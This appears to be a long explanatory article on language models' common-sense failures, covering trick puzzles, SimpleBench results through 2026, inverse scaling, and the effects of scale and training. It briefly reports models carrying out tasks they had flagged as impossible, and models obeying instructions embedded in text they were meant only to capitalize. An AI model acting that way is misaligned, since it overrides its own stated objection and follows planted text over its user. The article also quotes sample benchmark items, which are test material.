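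In another old puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote in its answer that the wolf could stay with the goat because the cabbage was no longer a threat. In the puzzle, the wolf would eat the goat and the goat would eat the cabbage, so the answer again includes the right elements but mixes up who eats whom.

These answers date from April 2024. Song and colleagues describe a similar weakness in tests of whether a model can work out what someone else believes. For example, a person who sees a closed, mislabelled box will expect it to contain what the label says. GPT-3 largely failed such tests. GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of the standard ones, but small changes to a test can still make them answer incorrectly.

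An altered riddle also tests whether a model is repeating a memorized answer. If the model gives the solution to the original riddle, its error comes from the resemblance between the two. Memorization is a weaker explanation for any other wrong answer, such as the one GPT-4 Turbo gave to the question about bricks.

### Testing the surface-cue explanation

Models may make all these errors because they follow a surface cue that usually goes with one answer. This explanation is easy to give after the fact, since almost any wrong question-and-answer pair has some feature that could be blamed. Testing it requires an experiment that changes the cue or the requirement and keeps everything else the same.

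Li and colleagues tested the seven open-weight models from their car wash experiment with the distance hidden, replaced with neutral wording or contradicted. Each change moved every model towards driving. Changing the words about washing the car, which contain the actual reason to drive, had smaller effects that went in no consistent direction.

They also tested 14 models on 19 scenarios, each written in three versions with a strong, medium or weak form of the same cue. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one, and 12 of the models followed this order. The requirement was the same in all three versions, so a model that based its answer only on the requirement would have scored the same on each.

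Their 100 paired scenarios test the opposite change. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes the requirement, because a person can carry a lamp. If p₁ is the probability that a model chooses the more demanding option when the requirement applies, and p₀ the probability that it does so when the requirement is absent, then

S = p₁ − p₀

measures how far the requirement affects its choice. A perfect model has S = 1. A model that always takes the more demanding option has S = 0, although it gets every question right if the test includes only versions with the requirement.

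| | Requirement applies (p₁) | Requirement absent (p₀) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

GPT-5.4 got 92% of the choices right when the requirement applied, but 69% when it didn't. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, was about 80%. All ten models scored higher on the usual kind of test than on the paired one.

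This is a serious problem for collections like BrainBench, which has no questions where the obvious answer is correct. A model that had learned to reject the obvious answer would score well on it, but might also tell people to drive across the street for a gift card instead of walking. The 31-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 could come partly from this habit as well as from better reasoning.

The requirement does have an effect, however. Even Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the ten models, was twice as likely to choose the demanding option when it was needed as when it wasn't. The results fit an explanation in which both the cue and the requirement influence the answer, but a strong enough cue outweighs the requirement.

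Models follow the cue most often when something has to be present at the destination. In these scenarios the ten models made the right choice 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for the other types of requirement. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. Presence also scored lowest in the earlier set of scenarios with 14 models, at 61.5% compared with at least 81.7% for every other type. Tang's lowest category average was for this type too. The car wash type was thus unusually hard for models in all three sets of questions, although two of the sets come from the same researchers and all three drew on the original question.

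Noticing the requirement isn't always enough. Wu and colleagues found that models often pointed out that a task was impossible and then carried it out anyway. They report that GLM-5.1 did this in 86.2% of cases once it had recognized the trap, but their calculation excludes cases in which it recognized the trap and refused. With those included, the share is roughly 60% for GLM-5.1 and about 20% for Claude Opus 4.7. Cues don't fully explain these answers, since the model had already stated the right objection. It may have been trying to comply with the user's request.

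### Trick wording

Critics reply that some of these questions are badly worded. Santilli, in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong by Sean Williams and James Huckle*, calls many of the 30 questions extremely subjective. One asks for the best way to find the fastest of six horses. Racing them all together is quick, but timing them one by one avoids giving any horse a better lane. Another asks for a sentence without any words that appear in the Bible, a task many people would also fail.

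Williams and Huckle's own follow-up suggests that ambiguity may have been part of the problem. They let the models ask clarifying questions, answered them, and then asked the original question again. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 38% to 52%, and Llama 3 70B's from 27% to 47%. But an answer to a clarifying question can also reveal the point the model had missed, and even with this help GPT-4 Turbo lost nearly half the marks.

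Ambiguity can't explain the results of the Alice puzzle as easily. Alice's brother could be a half-brother with other sisters, but that is equally possible for every pair of numbers, so it wouldn't explain any difference in results between them. Ambiguity also explains the results on Li's scenarios less easily, because trained raters agreed on the answer to both versions in each pair.

### People make mistakes too

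Fourteen people took Williams and Huckle's questions as an online quiz and averaged 86%. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a larger collection of trick questions. These samples are too small to show much about adults in general, and people who volunteer for such a quiz probably enjoy puzzles. Still, the gap between 86% and GPT-4 Turbo's 38% is too large to be explained by the choice of volunteers.

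On other questions, people do much worse. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) describes experiments with questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, such as which year Germany won the Second World War. People gave the correct response about a third of the time and the tempting one about 60% of the time. Most of them surely know that Germany lost but don't apply that fact, which is the same fault that Tang finds in models. Since most adults fail such questions, a model's wrong answer isn't a common-sense failure.

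People did far better in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), which used questions about short, plain sentences. They were mostly right and almost never changed their answer when a question was repeated. The seven models, which included ChatGPT-4 and Llama 2, performed at chance level on average. Those models are now old, but the human result is still useful. A model that answers plain questions correctly in eight runs out of ten may be less reliable than a person with the same accuracy, because the person tends to make the same mistakes each time.

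### Questions chosen because models fail them

Williams and Huckle kept a question only if at least one of their seven models got it wrong. This lowers the scores of all seven. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. At least one of them then fails 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% of the questions. On those questions, the expected accuracy of each model is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9⁶) / (1 − 0.9⁷) ≈ 81%.

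The effect would be far larger if all seven models always failed the same questions, because the collection would then contain only those questions and an accuracy of 90% would fall to zero. The human score isn't lowered in this way, because nobody removed the questions that people found easy.

Tang also started from known failures, but the finished test includes ten questions that all eight models got right every time. This suggests that Tang selected less strictly for failure than Wu and colleagues, who kept rewriting questions until a model failed them.

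Comparing two versions of one question largely avoids this problem. Nezhurina and colleagues may have picked the Alice puzzle because models do badly on it, but that choice wouldn't explain why GPT-4 succeeds with one pair of numbers and fails with another.

Selection also distorts comparisons with later models. In the example above, suppose a new model is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the seven old models. It would score 90% on the selected questions, while the old models score 81%, so it would appear nine percentage points better even though it is no more accurate overall.

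## The same questions put to successive releases

The fairest way to compare releases is to give them the same questions. One of the earliest such comparisons began in January 2020, when Gary Marcus published a list of easy prompts that GPT-2 had failed. GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, could only continue a text, so Marcus gave it the beginning of a statement to complete.

### The prompts that defeated GPT-2 and GPT-3

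Later in 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis published a second list, this time of failures by GPT-3. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the newest version of GPT-3 nine prompts from the first list and six from the second. The table shows six of the 15 results from Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, with Alexander's verdicts.

| Prompt, shortened | Older model's continuation | Newer GPT-3's continuation | Verdict on the newer one |
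|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another. The total is | Five | Three | Right |
| I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent | English | German | Right |
| I left my keys in the pub and went home. My keys are now | On an old genie in a tower in England | In my purse | Wrong |
| You add a little grape juice to your cranberry juice and drink it. | You are now dead | You take a sip to see if the taste has suffered | Right |
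| The table is wider than the doorway, so you have to | Remove the door, then saw it in half | Remove the table's legs | Right |
| A lawyer's suit is stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean. | The lawyer wears it to court | The lawyer wears it, though it isn't normal court dress | Half right |

Of the 15 continuations, nine were clearly right, three were clearly wrong and three were debatable. That is an improvement on the older models, which had failed all 15, but it doesn't quite support Alexander's conclusion that each of Marcus's examples "gets corrected within a year or two".

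For each GPT-2 prompt, Alexander also tried a similar example, in case OpenAI had corrected Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had. Trying similar examples is the right way to check for such corrections, but one per prompt is a weak test.

Alexander blames some of the remaining errors on the prompts. The newer GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus would count as wrong because Trenton is in New Jersey. But Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so an American who mentions being fluent probably means in another language. When Alexander asked for the first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.

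Alexander had to reword the prompt about the keys twice. In response to the first new version, the model wrote that keys left in a bar would be gone the next morning. When Alexander then asked a direct question, the model answered that they were on the table in the bar. Rewording can show that a model has the relevant knowledge, but Alexander reworded only the prompts that the model had got wrong, and did not test whether rewording the others would turn right answers into wrong ones.

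The original prompts were also a biased sample. Marcus and Davis write that they designed the prompts to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompts that the game answered sensibly and did not record how many they dropped. The failures were real, but nobody can calculate how often GPT-3 failed from them. Part of the later improvement may come from this selection, as with other questions chosen because models fail them.

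### Alexander's prediction and Marcus's reply

Alexander was writing about a bet on image generators. The prediction was that within a year or two OpenAI would have a much larger but otherwise similar model that no longer made the mistakes people were pointing out. He used the text prompts as evidence that increasing a model's size removes such errors.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of model size in particular. Marcus identifies the newer model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human-written answers and human ratings. That training could explain much of the difference between a model that rambles about a genie and one that answers the question.

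In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted Alexander's argument as far as it went. In a passage that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten), Marcus agreed that any given example had become more likely to get a correct answer, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had been solved.

Alexander had already granted part of this, using the early chatbot ELIZA as an example. If you say "Hello" to ELIZA in the middle of a long conversation, it greets you as if you had just arrived. A new version could keep track of the conversation and avoid this mistake, but still have nothing like human intelligence. Alexander therefore claimed only that the listed failures were poor evidence for a permanent limit, not that he had proved Marcus wrong.

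The two positions conflict only over how often new models fail new questions. Davis kept finding failures. In tests from about 2024, an OpenAI model answered as though an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth. But Marcus and Davis list mistakes without saying how many questions Davis tried. Such a list could come from a model that fails one new question in three or from one that fails one in fifty.

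A small 2023 test, xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?*, gave two OpenAI models 1,000 sets of three everyday objects and asked which was the odd one out. The right answer was the one most people had chosen. GPT-3.5 scored 55% and GPT-4 scored 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. The improvement was probably larger than eight points, because GPT-3.5's score, unlike GPT-4's, came from a vote over three orderings of the objects. Voting added about six points when xcorr tried it with GPT-4.

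Asked to pick the odd one out from an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, most people picked the banana peel, presumably because it is the only natural object. GPT-4 picked the anchor because it is heavy. As xcorr acknowledges, such questions have no objectively correct answer, so GPT-4's choice is evidence that it sorts objects differently from most people, not that it lacks a fact they know.

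### How models used up the older tests

Researchers had meanwhile built much larger tests of common sense, and three from 2019 became standard. In HellaSwag, the model chooses among four continuations of an everyday scene. In PIQA, it chooses which of two methods would work for a household task. WinoGrande has about 44,000 Winograd-style puzzles. People score around 95% on each test.

When HellaSwag came out, the best models scored below 48%. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4, about the same as people. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, still behind people but close enough that the test could no longer separate good models clearly. This happens when a large part of the remaining errors may be due to faults in the test itself.

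These tests had many faults. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong continuations, and many of them make little sense. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, reported in 2022 that 36% of the questions it sampled contained errors. A model can still score highly on bad questions by learning which kind of sentence tends to be the official answer, so GPT-4's 95% on HellaSwag doesn't show how its common sense compares with that of adults.

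Contamination was another concern, although it is easy to overstate. OpenAI found that 29% of PIQA's questions overlapped with text in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 scored about three points lower on the remaining questions, as it would if it had memorized some answers. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity for memorizing, showed a similar drop, so OpenAI suspected that the overlapping questions were easier.

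### SimpleBench from 2024 to 2026

SimpleBench avoids some of these problems and has run long enough to cover several generations of models. Philip, who makes the AI Explained videos, started it in 2024 after finding many errors in another popular test. According to *SimpleBench* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such tests, the test has 213 questions with six options each. Every model answers each question five times, and its score is its average accuracy over the five runs.

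The project has published a few sample questions, which also appear in *Simple Bench Public*. In one, Beth puts four ice cubes into a frying pan in the first minute, five in the second, some more in the third and none in the fourth. She added an average of five per minute while the pan was frying an egg. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? The right answer is zero, because ice melts in a pan hot enough to fry an egg. An average of five over four minutes makes 20 cubes, so 11 went in during the third minute, and both 11 and 20 are among the options.

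Random guessing would score about 17%. GPT-4o Mini scored 10.7%, which suggests that it chose such wrong options more often than it would have by chance.

The next table shows how the top of the leaderboard changed. The first three scores come from SimpleBench. Doroshenko (2026) recorded the last two in *AI Benchmark Digest* on 11 June, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead.

| Model | Score | Points below the human baseline of 83.7% | Wrong answers |
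|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 41.7% | 42.0 | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 62.4% | 21.3 | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 76.4% | 7.3 | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | 79.6% | 4.1 | 20.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 81.9% | 1.8 | 18.1% |

The size of the latest gains depends on how one measures them. If a score rises from s₁ to s₂ and people score h, then

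share of the gap closed = (s₂ − s₁) / (h − s₁),

share of errors removed = (s₂ − s₁) / (100 − s₁).

The score rose by 5.5 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5. This closed 75% of the gap to the human baseline (5.5 of 7.3 points) but removed only 23% of the errors (5.5 of 23.6 points), so Claude Fable 5 still makes more than three quarters as many mistakes as Gemini 3 Pro.

The first measure is suited to judging whether models have caught up with people. The second is more useful to someone who has to check the answers, because the amount of correction needed depends on how many errors the model makes, regardless of how many a person would have made.

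The second measure also shows large progress over a longer period. The best model's error rate fell by about half, from 37.6% in June 2025 to 18.1% in June 2026. Results also improved on compass questions from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, and on BrainBench from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

The way questions were selected explains little of the recent improvement. SimpleBench's makers wanted questions that would challenge the models of 2024, so those models' scores may be too low, for the same reason as with Williams and Huckle's collection. But the makers can't have picked questions to defeat Gemini 2.5 Pro or any later model in the table, because none of those models existed yet.

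### What the human baseline can support

The human figure of 83.7% comes from nine people. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a company that makes an AI browser, adds that each of them answered 25 randomly selected questions. They were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. If that is right, the baseline rests on 225 answers, and its standard error is

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 2.5 percentage points.

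The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 5 points either way, which puts the human average between about 79% and 88.5%. The real margin is probably wider, because some people are better at trick questions than others and nine people are too few to average out these differences. The details also can't be exactly as described, since no whole number of right answers out of 225 gives 83.7%. A few discarded answers would explain this and would hardly change the margin.

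Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 both fall within the range, so the data can't show whether they still score below people. The 75% figure is just as uncertain. If people average 88.5%, the step from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5 closed 45% of the gap. If they average 79%, Claude Fable 5 has already passed them. An earlier version of the site claimed that English speakers could score 90% or more, and against that baseline the step closed at most 40% of the gap. The share of errors removed is 23% in every case because it doesn't depend on the human baseline.

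Another problem with treating 83.7% as the target is that only about one person answered each question on average (225 answers to 213 questions). A wrong answer could mean that the question is bad, that it is hard for most people, or that one person was careless. The data therefore don't show which questions most adults get right, and only those questions can reveal a common-sense failure. A model could match the human average while failing questions that nearly everyone answers correctly, if it made up the difference on questions that many people get wrong.

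Asking 30 people each question would take 6,390 answers. That would be a smaller survey than Rapidata's, which asked 10,000 people the car wash question.

### Has a model passed the baseline?

Tabbit reports that by 8 September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, both above the 83.7% baseline. GPT-6 Astra was just below it at 83.6%. Tabbit marks these figures as unverified because it couldn't recheck the original source. The introduction on SimpleBench's site still names Claude Fable 5 as the top model, but introductions often lag behind leaderboards, so the higher scores may well be right.

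If they are, Claude Fable 5.1 removed another 26% of the errors within three months. It would still get 13.4% of the answers wrong, equivalent to about 29 questions per run. Its 2.9-point lead over the nine people is also well within their margin of error, so it would remain unproven whether a model has overtaken people on this test.

The average also leaves out consistency, which SimpleBench could report from its five runs of each question.

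### What else could raise the scores

SimpleBench keeps most of its questions private so that models can't read them on the web. This protection is incomplete because testing a model that only its developer runs requires sending the developer the questions, and SimpleBench has done this for release after release. The developer doesn't receive the answers, but its staff could work them out.

OpenAI probably did not train on these questions, at least in 2025. Such training should have raised its later models' scores, but two successors to GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-5 did, as the next part shows.

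Keeping the questions private gives less protection against training on similar ones. The published samples show what the questions are like, and a developer could write thousands more with melting ice and other hidden obstacles. A model trained on those would never have seen the private questions, and its higher score would reflect a real ability to spot such traps. But the ability might be narrow, as it was when Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the Alice puzzle.

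Better prompts seem to matter less. The SimpleBench team tried a prompt designed for the test on some of the models and found only slight improvements. But the standard prompt already helps by describing the model as an expert at reasoning who always picks the most realistic answer, which in Beth's question is a hint to think about the pan. Most people don't add this to their questions, so the scores may be somewhat higher than ordinary users would get. All the models get nearly the same prompt, so it can't explain much of the rise in scores.

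Claude Fable 5's score is harder to interpret because the model refuses some requests for safety reasons, and a tester can have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer those instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the combination scored 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference in the average over a broader set of tests was only 0.22 points. The effect on SimpleBench is probably small, since questions about things like ice cubes give little reason for a safety refusal.

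### Newer releases that did worse

The top score on a leaderboard can't fall when a company releases a weaker model, because the old record stands. Scores for one company's successive models show what its customers would have got with each release. The table lists OpenAI's main models in order of release and omits GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and the smaller models. "High" refers to the amount of reasoning. The GPT-5.2 score comes from AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 scores just 45.8% on SimpleBench*, a weaker source than the leaderboard, which supplied the other scores.

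| Model | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.1% | |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 17.8% | −7.3 |
| o1-preview | 41.7% | +23.9 |
| o1 (high) | 40.1% | −1.6 |
| o3 (high) | 53.1% | +13.0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 56.7% | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 53.2% | −3.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | −7.4 |

Scores fell in four of the seven steps, although the two largest changes by far were gains. With five runs of 213 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 2 points, so chance could explain the small drops with o1 and GPT-5.1, but not easily the drops of more than 7 points.

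The SimpleBench team suggests that OpenAI tuned GPT-4o for industrial uses such as mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning. Nobody has tested this. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o may have been a smaller model than GPT-4 Turbo, since OpenAI sold it at half the price.

The drops in SimpleBench scores after GPT-5 fit Opper's car wash results, where GPT-5 also beat its two successors. GPT-5.1's low score on the formal compass test probably came from reasoning very little by default, but that explains its SimpleBench score less well, because SimpleBench ran it at its high setting. Reasoning effort still affects scores, as the same version of o1 scored 36.7% with medium reasoning and 40.1% with high. GPT-5.2's result would therefore be less surprising if it had reasoned less than GPT-5.

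Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking scored 45.5%, effectively the same as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 46.4%. DeepSeek's models improved with each update, from 18.9% for V3 to 27.2% for its March 2025 version and 40.0% for V3.1.

A user who switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025 therefore got worse answers to trick questions, while the record score rose from 62.4% to 76.4%. GPT-5.2 was stronger for many other purposes, and OpenAI's scores later recovered if Tabbit's figure for GPT-6 Astra is correct. But anyone who relies on a model for a particular kind of question needs to test a new release on those questions before switching, even when its general scores are higher.

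### New questions for newer models

Researchers write a new test when the best models approach the maximum score on an existing one. Google's Humanity's First Exam contains 544 elementary prompts, some with images, that cover 20 basic abilities. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The test also includes slight variations of the tasks and measures whether a model gets them right every time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress over six months.

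Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This will keep the test difficult, but it means choosing questions because models fail them, which made Marcus and Davis's lists hard to interpret. A model's score will drop when Google adds these questions, even though the model hasn't changed. To follow progress from release to release, Google would have to keep reporting scores on the original 544 prompts separately.

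Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian wrote 522 questions about images and videos for another new test, Humanity's Sixth Sense, such as whether a car will fit between two parked cars, or who in a room has the unspoken authority. People scored 93.1%. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came first among 25 models with 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 44.6%. Half of the models scored 30.9% or less.

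GPT-6 Astra trails people by almost 40 points here, although Tabbit reports that it matches them on SimpleBench. The researchers attributed 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to errors in vision and only 5% to errors in reasoning. The models typically missed a visual detail that the answer depended on, much as Claude misread which angle a label belonged to in the ninth-grader's geometry problem. Longer reasoning, at about 4,000 tokens per answer, didn't fix these errors and sometimes made the answers worse.

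The division between vision and reasoning may be less clear than these percentages suggest. A person looks at the width of the gap between the parked cars because the question makes it important. A model that overlooks the width may have failed to detect it or failed to infer that it was relevant. Giving the same models an accurate written description of each scene, with the important details mixed in among unimportant ones, would help to tell these two failures apart.

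## What removes an error: scale, reasoning training or human correction

A new release can differ from its predecessor in size, training data, human feedback and reasoning at once, so its scores don't show which change removed an error. Experiments that vary mainly one of these are more informative. They also give some idea of how much human work each remedy takes, and whether it fixes errors generally or only the ones it targets.

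### Larger models

Scale means more parameters, more training text and more computation, and it doesn't require anyone to find or correct individual errors. As scale grows, a model's average loss per word, the −log p that training tries to lower, falls in a fairly regular way. Researchers describe this with a formula such as

L = aC⁻ᵇ,

where C is the amount of computation, and a and b are positive constants estimated from smaller models. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the computation would lower the loss by about 11%.

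A model that predicts text better usually gives more right answers, but it can also be more likely to repeat a wrong answer that resembles common text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. Of the 99 entries, 11 won third prizes and none met the criteria for a higher prize. Paid workers, who could look things up online, agreed with 98% to 100% of the official answers in samples from these 11 tasks. Most of the questions are easy enough to count as common sense.

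| Task | Example | Larger models before GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End this quote with "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow | Got worse in almost every series | Below guessing, and below every GPT-3 model |
| Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. So he has no pet. Is this correct? (Yes) | Fell from near 100% to near 0% in most series | Nearly perfect |
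| Pattern Match Suppression | Alternate A and B but end unexpectedly: A, B, A, B, A (A) | Fell from low scores to zero in most series | Above zero |
| Into the Unknown | Eric had everything for fish tacos but grilled the fish. Which helps explain why: nothing was missing, or a guest had an allergy? (The allergy) | Fell below guessing | Did well |

The right answer to every question in the John's pet task is "yes", so a model would score 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". Neither the fall nor GPT-4's high score is therefore good evidence of how well the models reason logically.

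In another task, a program had inserted "not" into multiple-choice questions, for example "A beagle is not a type of", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Suppose that a model knows the answer to the original question with probability k and, if it does, takes the "not" into account with probability n. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, its accuracy is

(1 − k) / 2 + kn.

A model that has learned none of the answers scores 50%. One that has learned 90% of them scores 14% if it detects only a tenth of the negations, and about 90% if it detects 95% of them. As long as a model detects fewer than half of the negations, learning more answers lowers its score. This simplifies the explanation that McKenzie and colleagues give for several of the tasks, in which larger models first master an easier task that resembles the real one. The car wash question may work similarly, since a model has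 to learn that people walk short distances before a short distance can mislead it.

If this explanation is right, scores should recover once models are large enough to do the real task. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Scores kept falling with size on only four tasks. They fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

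The recovery was often small, and Wei and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean the tasks are solved. Even the best model scored close to chance on the questions with "not". Putting one solved example in the prompt ended the decline on the four remaining tasks, and an example with written-out reasoning usually helped more. But people had to write those reasoning examples for each task, so the fix is specific to each task. Most users also don't put solved examples in their questions.

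Later models did well on several of these tasks. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, reran nine of them on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 with different amounts of reasoning. All three models scored above 98% on questions like the one about John's pet, though the same caution about "yes" applies. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made little difference, although Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with reasoning than without. These models were also trained differently from those in the contest, so their scores don't show that size alone removed the errors.

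Size doesn't help with every kind of question. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, compared 19 open models that take images as well as text, from four families. The largest model in each family had the highest or nearly the highest overall score on most tests. To look for exceptions, the researchers compared each pair of models within a family on each type of question, counting how many questions only the smaller model got right and how many only the larger one did.

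On a jigsaw task with 150 questions, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while the 30-billion version scored 60%. The smaller model was right on 45 questions that the larger one got wrong, and wrong on 9 that the larger one got right. Whether the 30-billion version counts as larger is debatable, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. But a 32-billion version that uses all its parameters also scored 22 points below the 4-billion model.

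Saxena and colleagues found that the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Some of these results are probably due to chance, since only 133 passed the usual test of statistical significance, before any correction for the number of comparisons. Thirteen types of question showed the pattern in at least three of the four families, which is harder to explain by chance or by one company's training. The researchers switched reasoning off, and models in one family can also differ in training data or in how they process images, so size may not be the only cause.

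In a similar result for text, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 test problems on which models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by 66.1% to 41.5%. The size of this gap means little, because the paper selected those problems for the smaller models' advantage. The share of problems, 7.7%, is more informative. Scale thus raises most scores, but nobody can count on it to remove a particular error.

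### Human ratings and the dispute over patching

Human feedback can change a model's answers to questions that no rater saw, because training adjusts parameters that the model uses for many tasks. The contest included models with and without such training. OpenAI had further trained one series of GPT-3 models on outputs that people had rated highly, and Anthropic had trained one of its series on human preferences.

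Training on human ratings made some errors worse. In one task, a model had to repeat a text exactly, including slips such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the slip more often, and this trend was stronger in the two series trained on human ratings. McKenzie and colleagues call this surprising, since the training was meant to make models follow instructions. The reason may be that people comparing two answers usually prefer the one without the spelling mistake.

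In another task, a model had to capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions in them, such as an order to list the Seven Dwarves. Among the large models, the two series trained with human ratings did worst, perhaps because they had become better at following all instructions, including those they should have ignored.

On other tasks, the ratings seem to have helped. The GPT-3 series trained with human ratings recovered on the questions with "not", while most other series kept getting worse. It was also the only series besides GPT-4 in which larger models ever broke the A-B pattern as instructed. Training with human ratings can therefore affect different tasks, removing one error and strengthening another. Song and colleagues similarly report in their survey that after developers reduce a reasoning bias in one context, it often returns in a new one.

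People have also suspected developers of correcting well-known errors by hand. The suspicion has some basis for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that got many of Marcus's prompts right, because Marcus's lists were public and OpenAI had people write sample answers to train the model. If users had typed those prompts into OpenAI's system, corrected answers could have entered the training data without anyone setting out to fix Marcus's examples.

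The main evidence against patching is that Alexander checked similar examples and found no sign of it. The remaining errors also count against it. In the results published on Astral Codex Ten, the newer model was given a prompt in which a bottle had broken and all the water had come out, and it wrote that about a third of a litre was left in the bottle. If OpenAI had gone through Marcus's list by hand, it would presumably have corrected this too.

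None of this rules out human correction of the answers to a few prompts. A better test would use many new questions of the same type and difficulty that differ from the published ones by more than a name, since the small Llama model trained on the Alice puzzle also solved the version about Bob.

### From mathematics to everyday questions

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs less human work. DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, without giving it any human-written reasoning to imitate. Much everyday advice cannot be checked against an answer key, so it matters whether training on mathematics also improves answers to everyday questions.

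Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by training three copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement, and its only feedback was whether its final answer was right. The other two learned to imitate a larger Qwen model's correct solutions, one with that model's long reasoning and one without it. Nobody wrote reasoning by hand for any of the three. The table shows scores in per cent.

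| Test | Before | Reinforcement | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Hallucination test (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

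MC-TACO is the closest of these benchmarks to the questions about car washes and compass directions, since it includes questions about things like how long everyday events last. Reinforcement learning on mathematics removed about 20% of the errors on MC-TACO, compared with 69% on MATH500. The training included no questions about everyday events, so the improvement on MC-TACO was transfer from mathematics, but most of the common-sense errors remained.

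The researchers' summary measure makes the transfer look larger. It divides the average relative gain on a group of tests by the average relative gain on mathematics, then multiplies by 100. For the four tests below MATH500 in the table, the model trained with reinforcement learning scores 29.3. But about 88% of the gain behind this figure comes from CoQA, where a rise from 10.0% to 28.2% counts as a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the figure would be about 5. The starting score of 10% also suggests that the untrained model often failed to answer in the required format, so some of the improvement may have been in formatting.

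Answer format may also explain part of the losses from imitation. Scores of 2.3% and 3.3% on HaluEval are so low that the models probably weren't answering in the required format. The copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning lost only 1.6 points on MC-TACO, so imitation alone did little harm to its common sense about time. Both copies trained by imitation improved on tests of science, medicine, coding and planning, from an average of 30.2% to about 45%. Reinforcement learning raised that average to about 51% (the paper reports 60.0%, but its four scores don't average to that).

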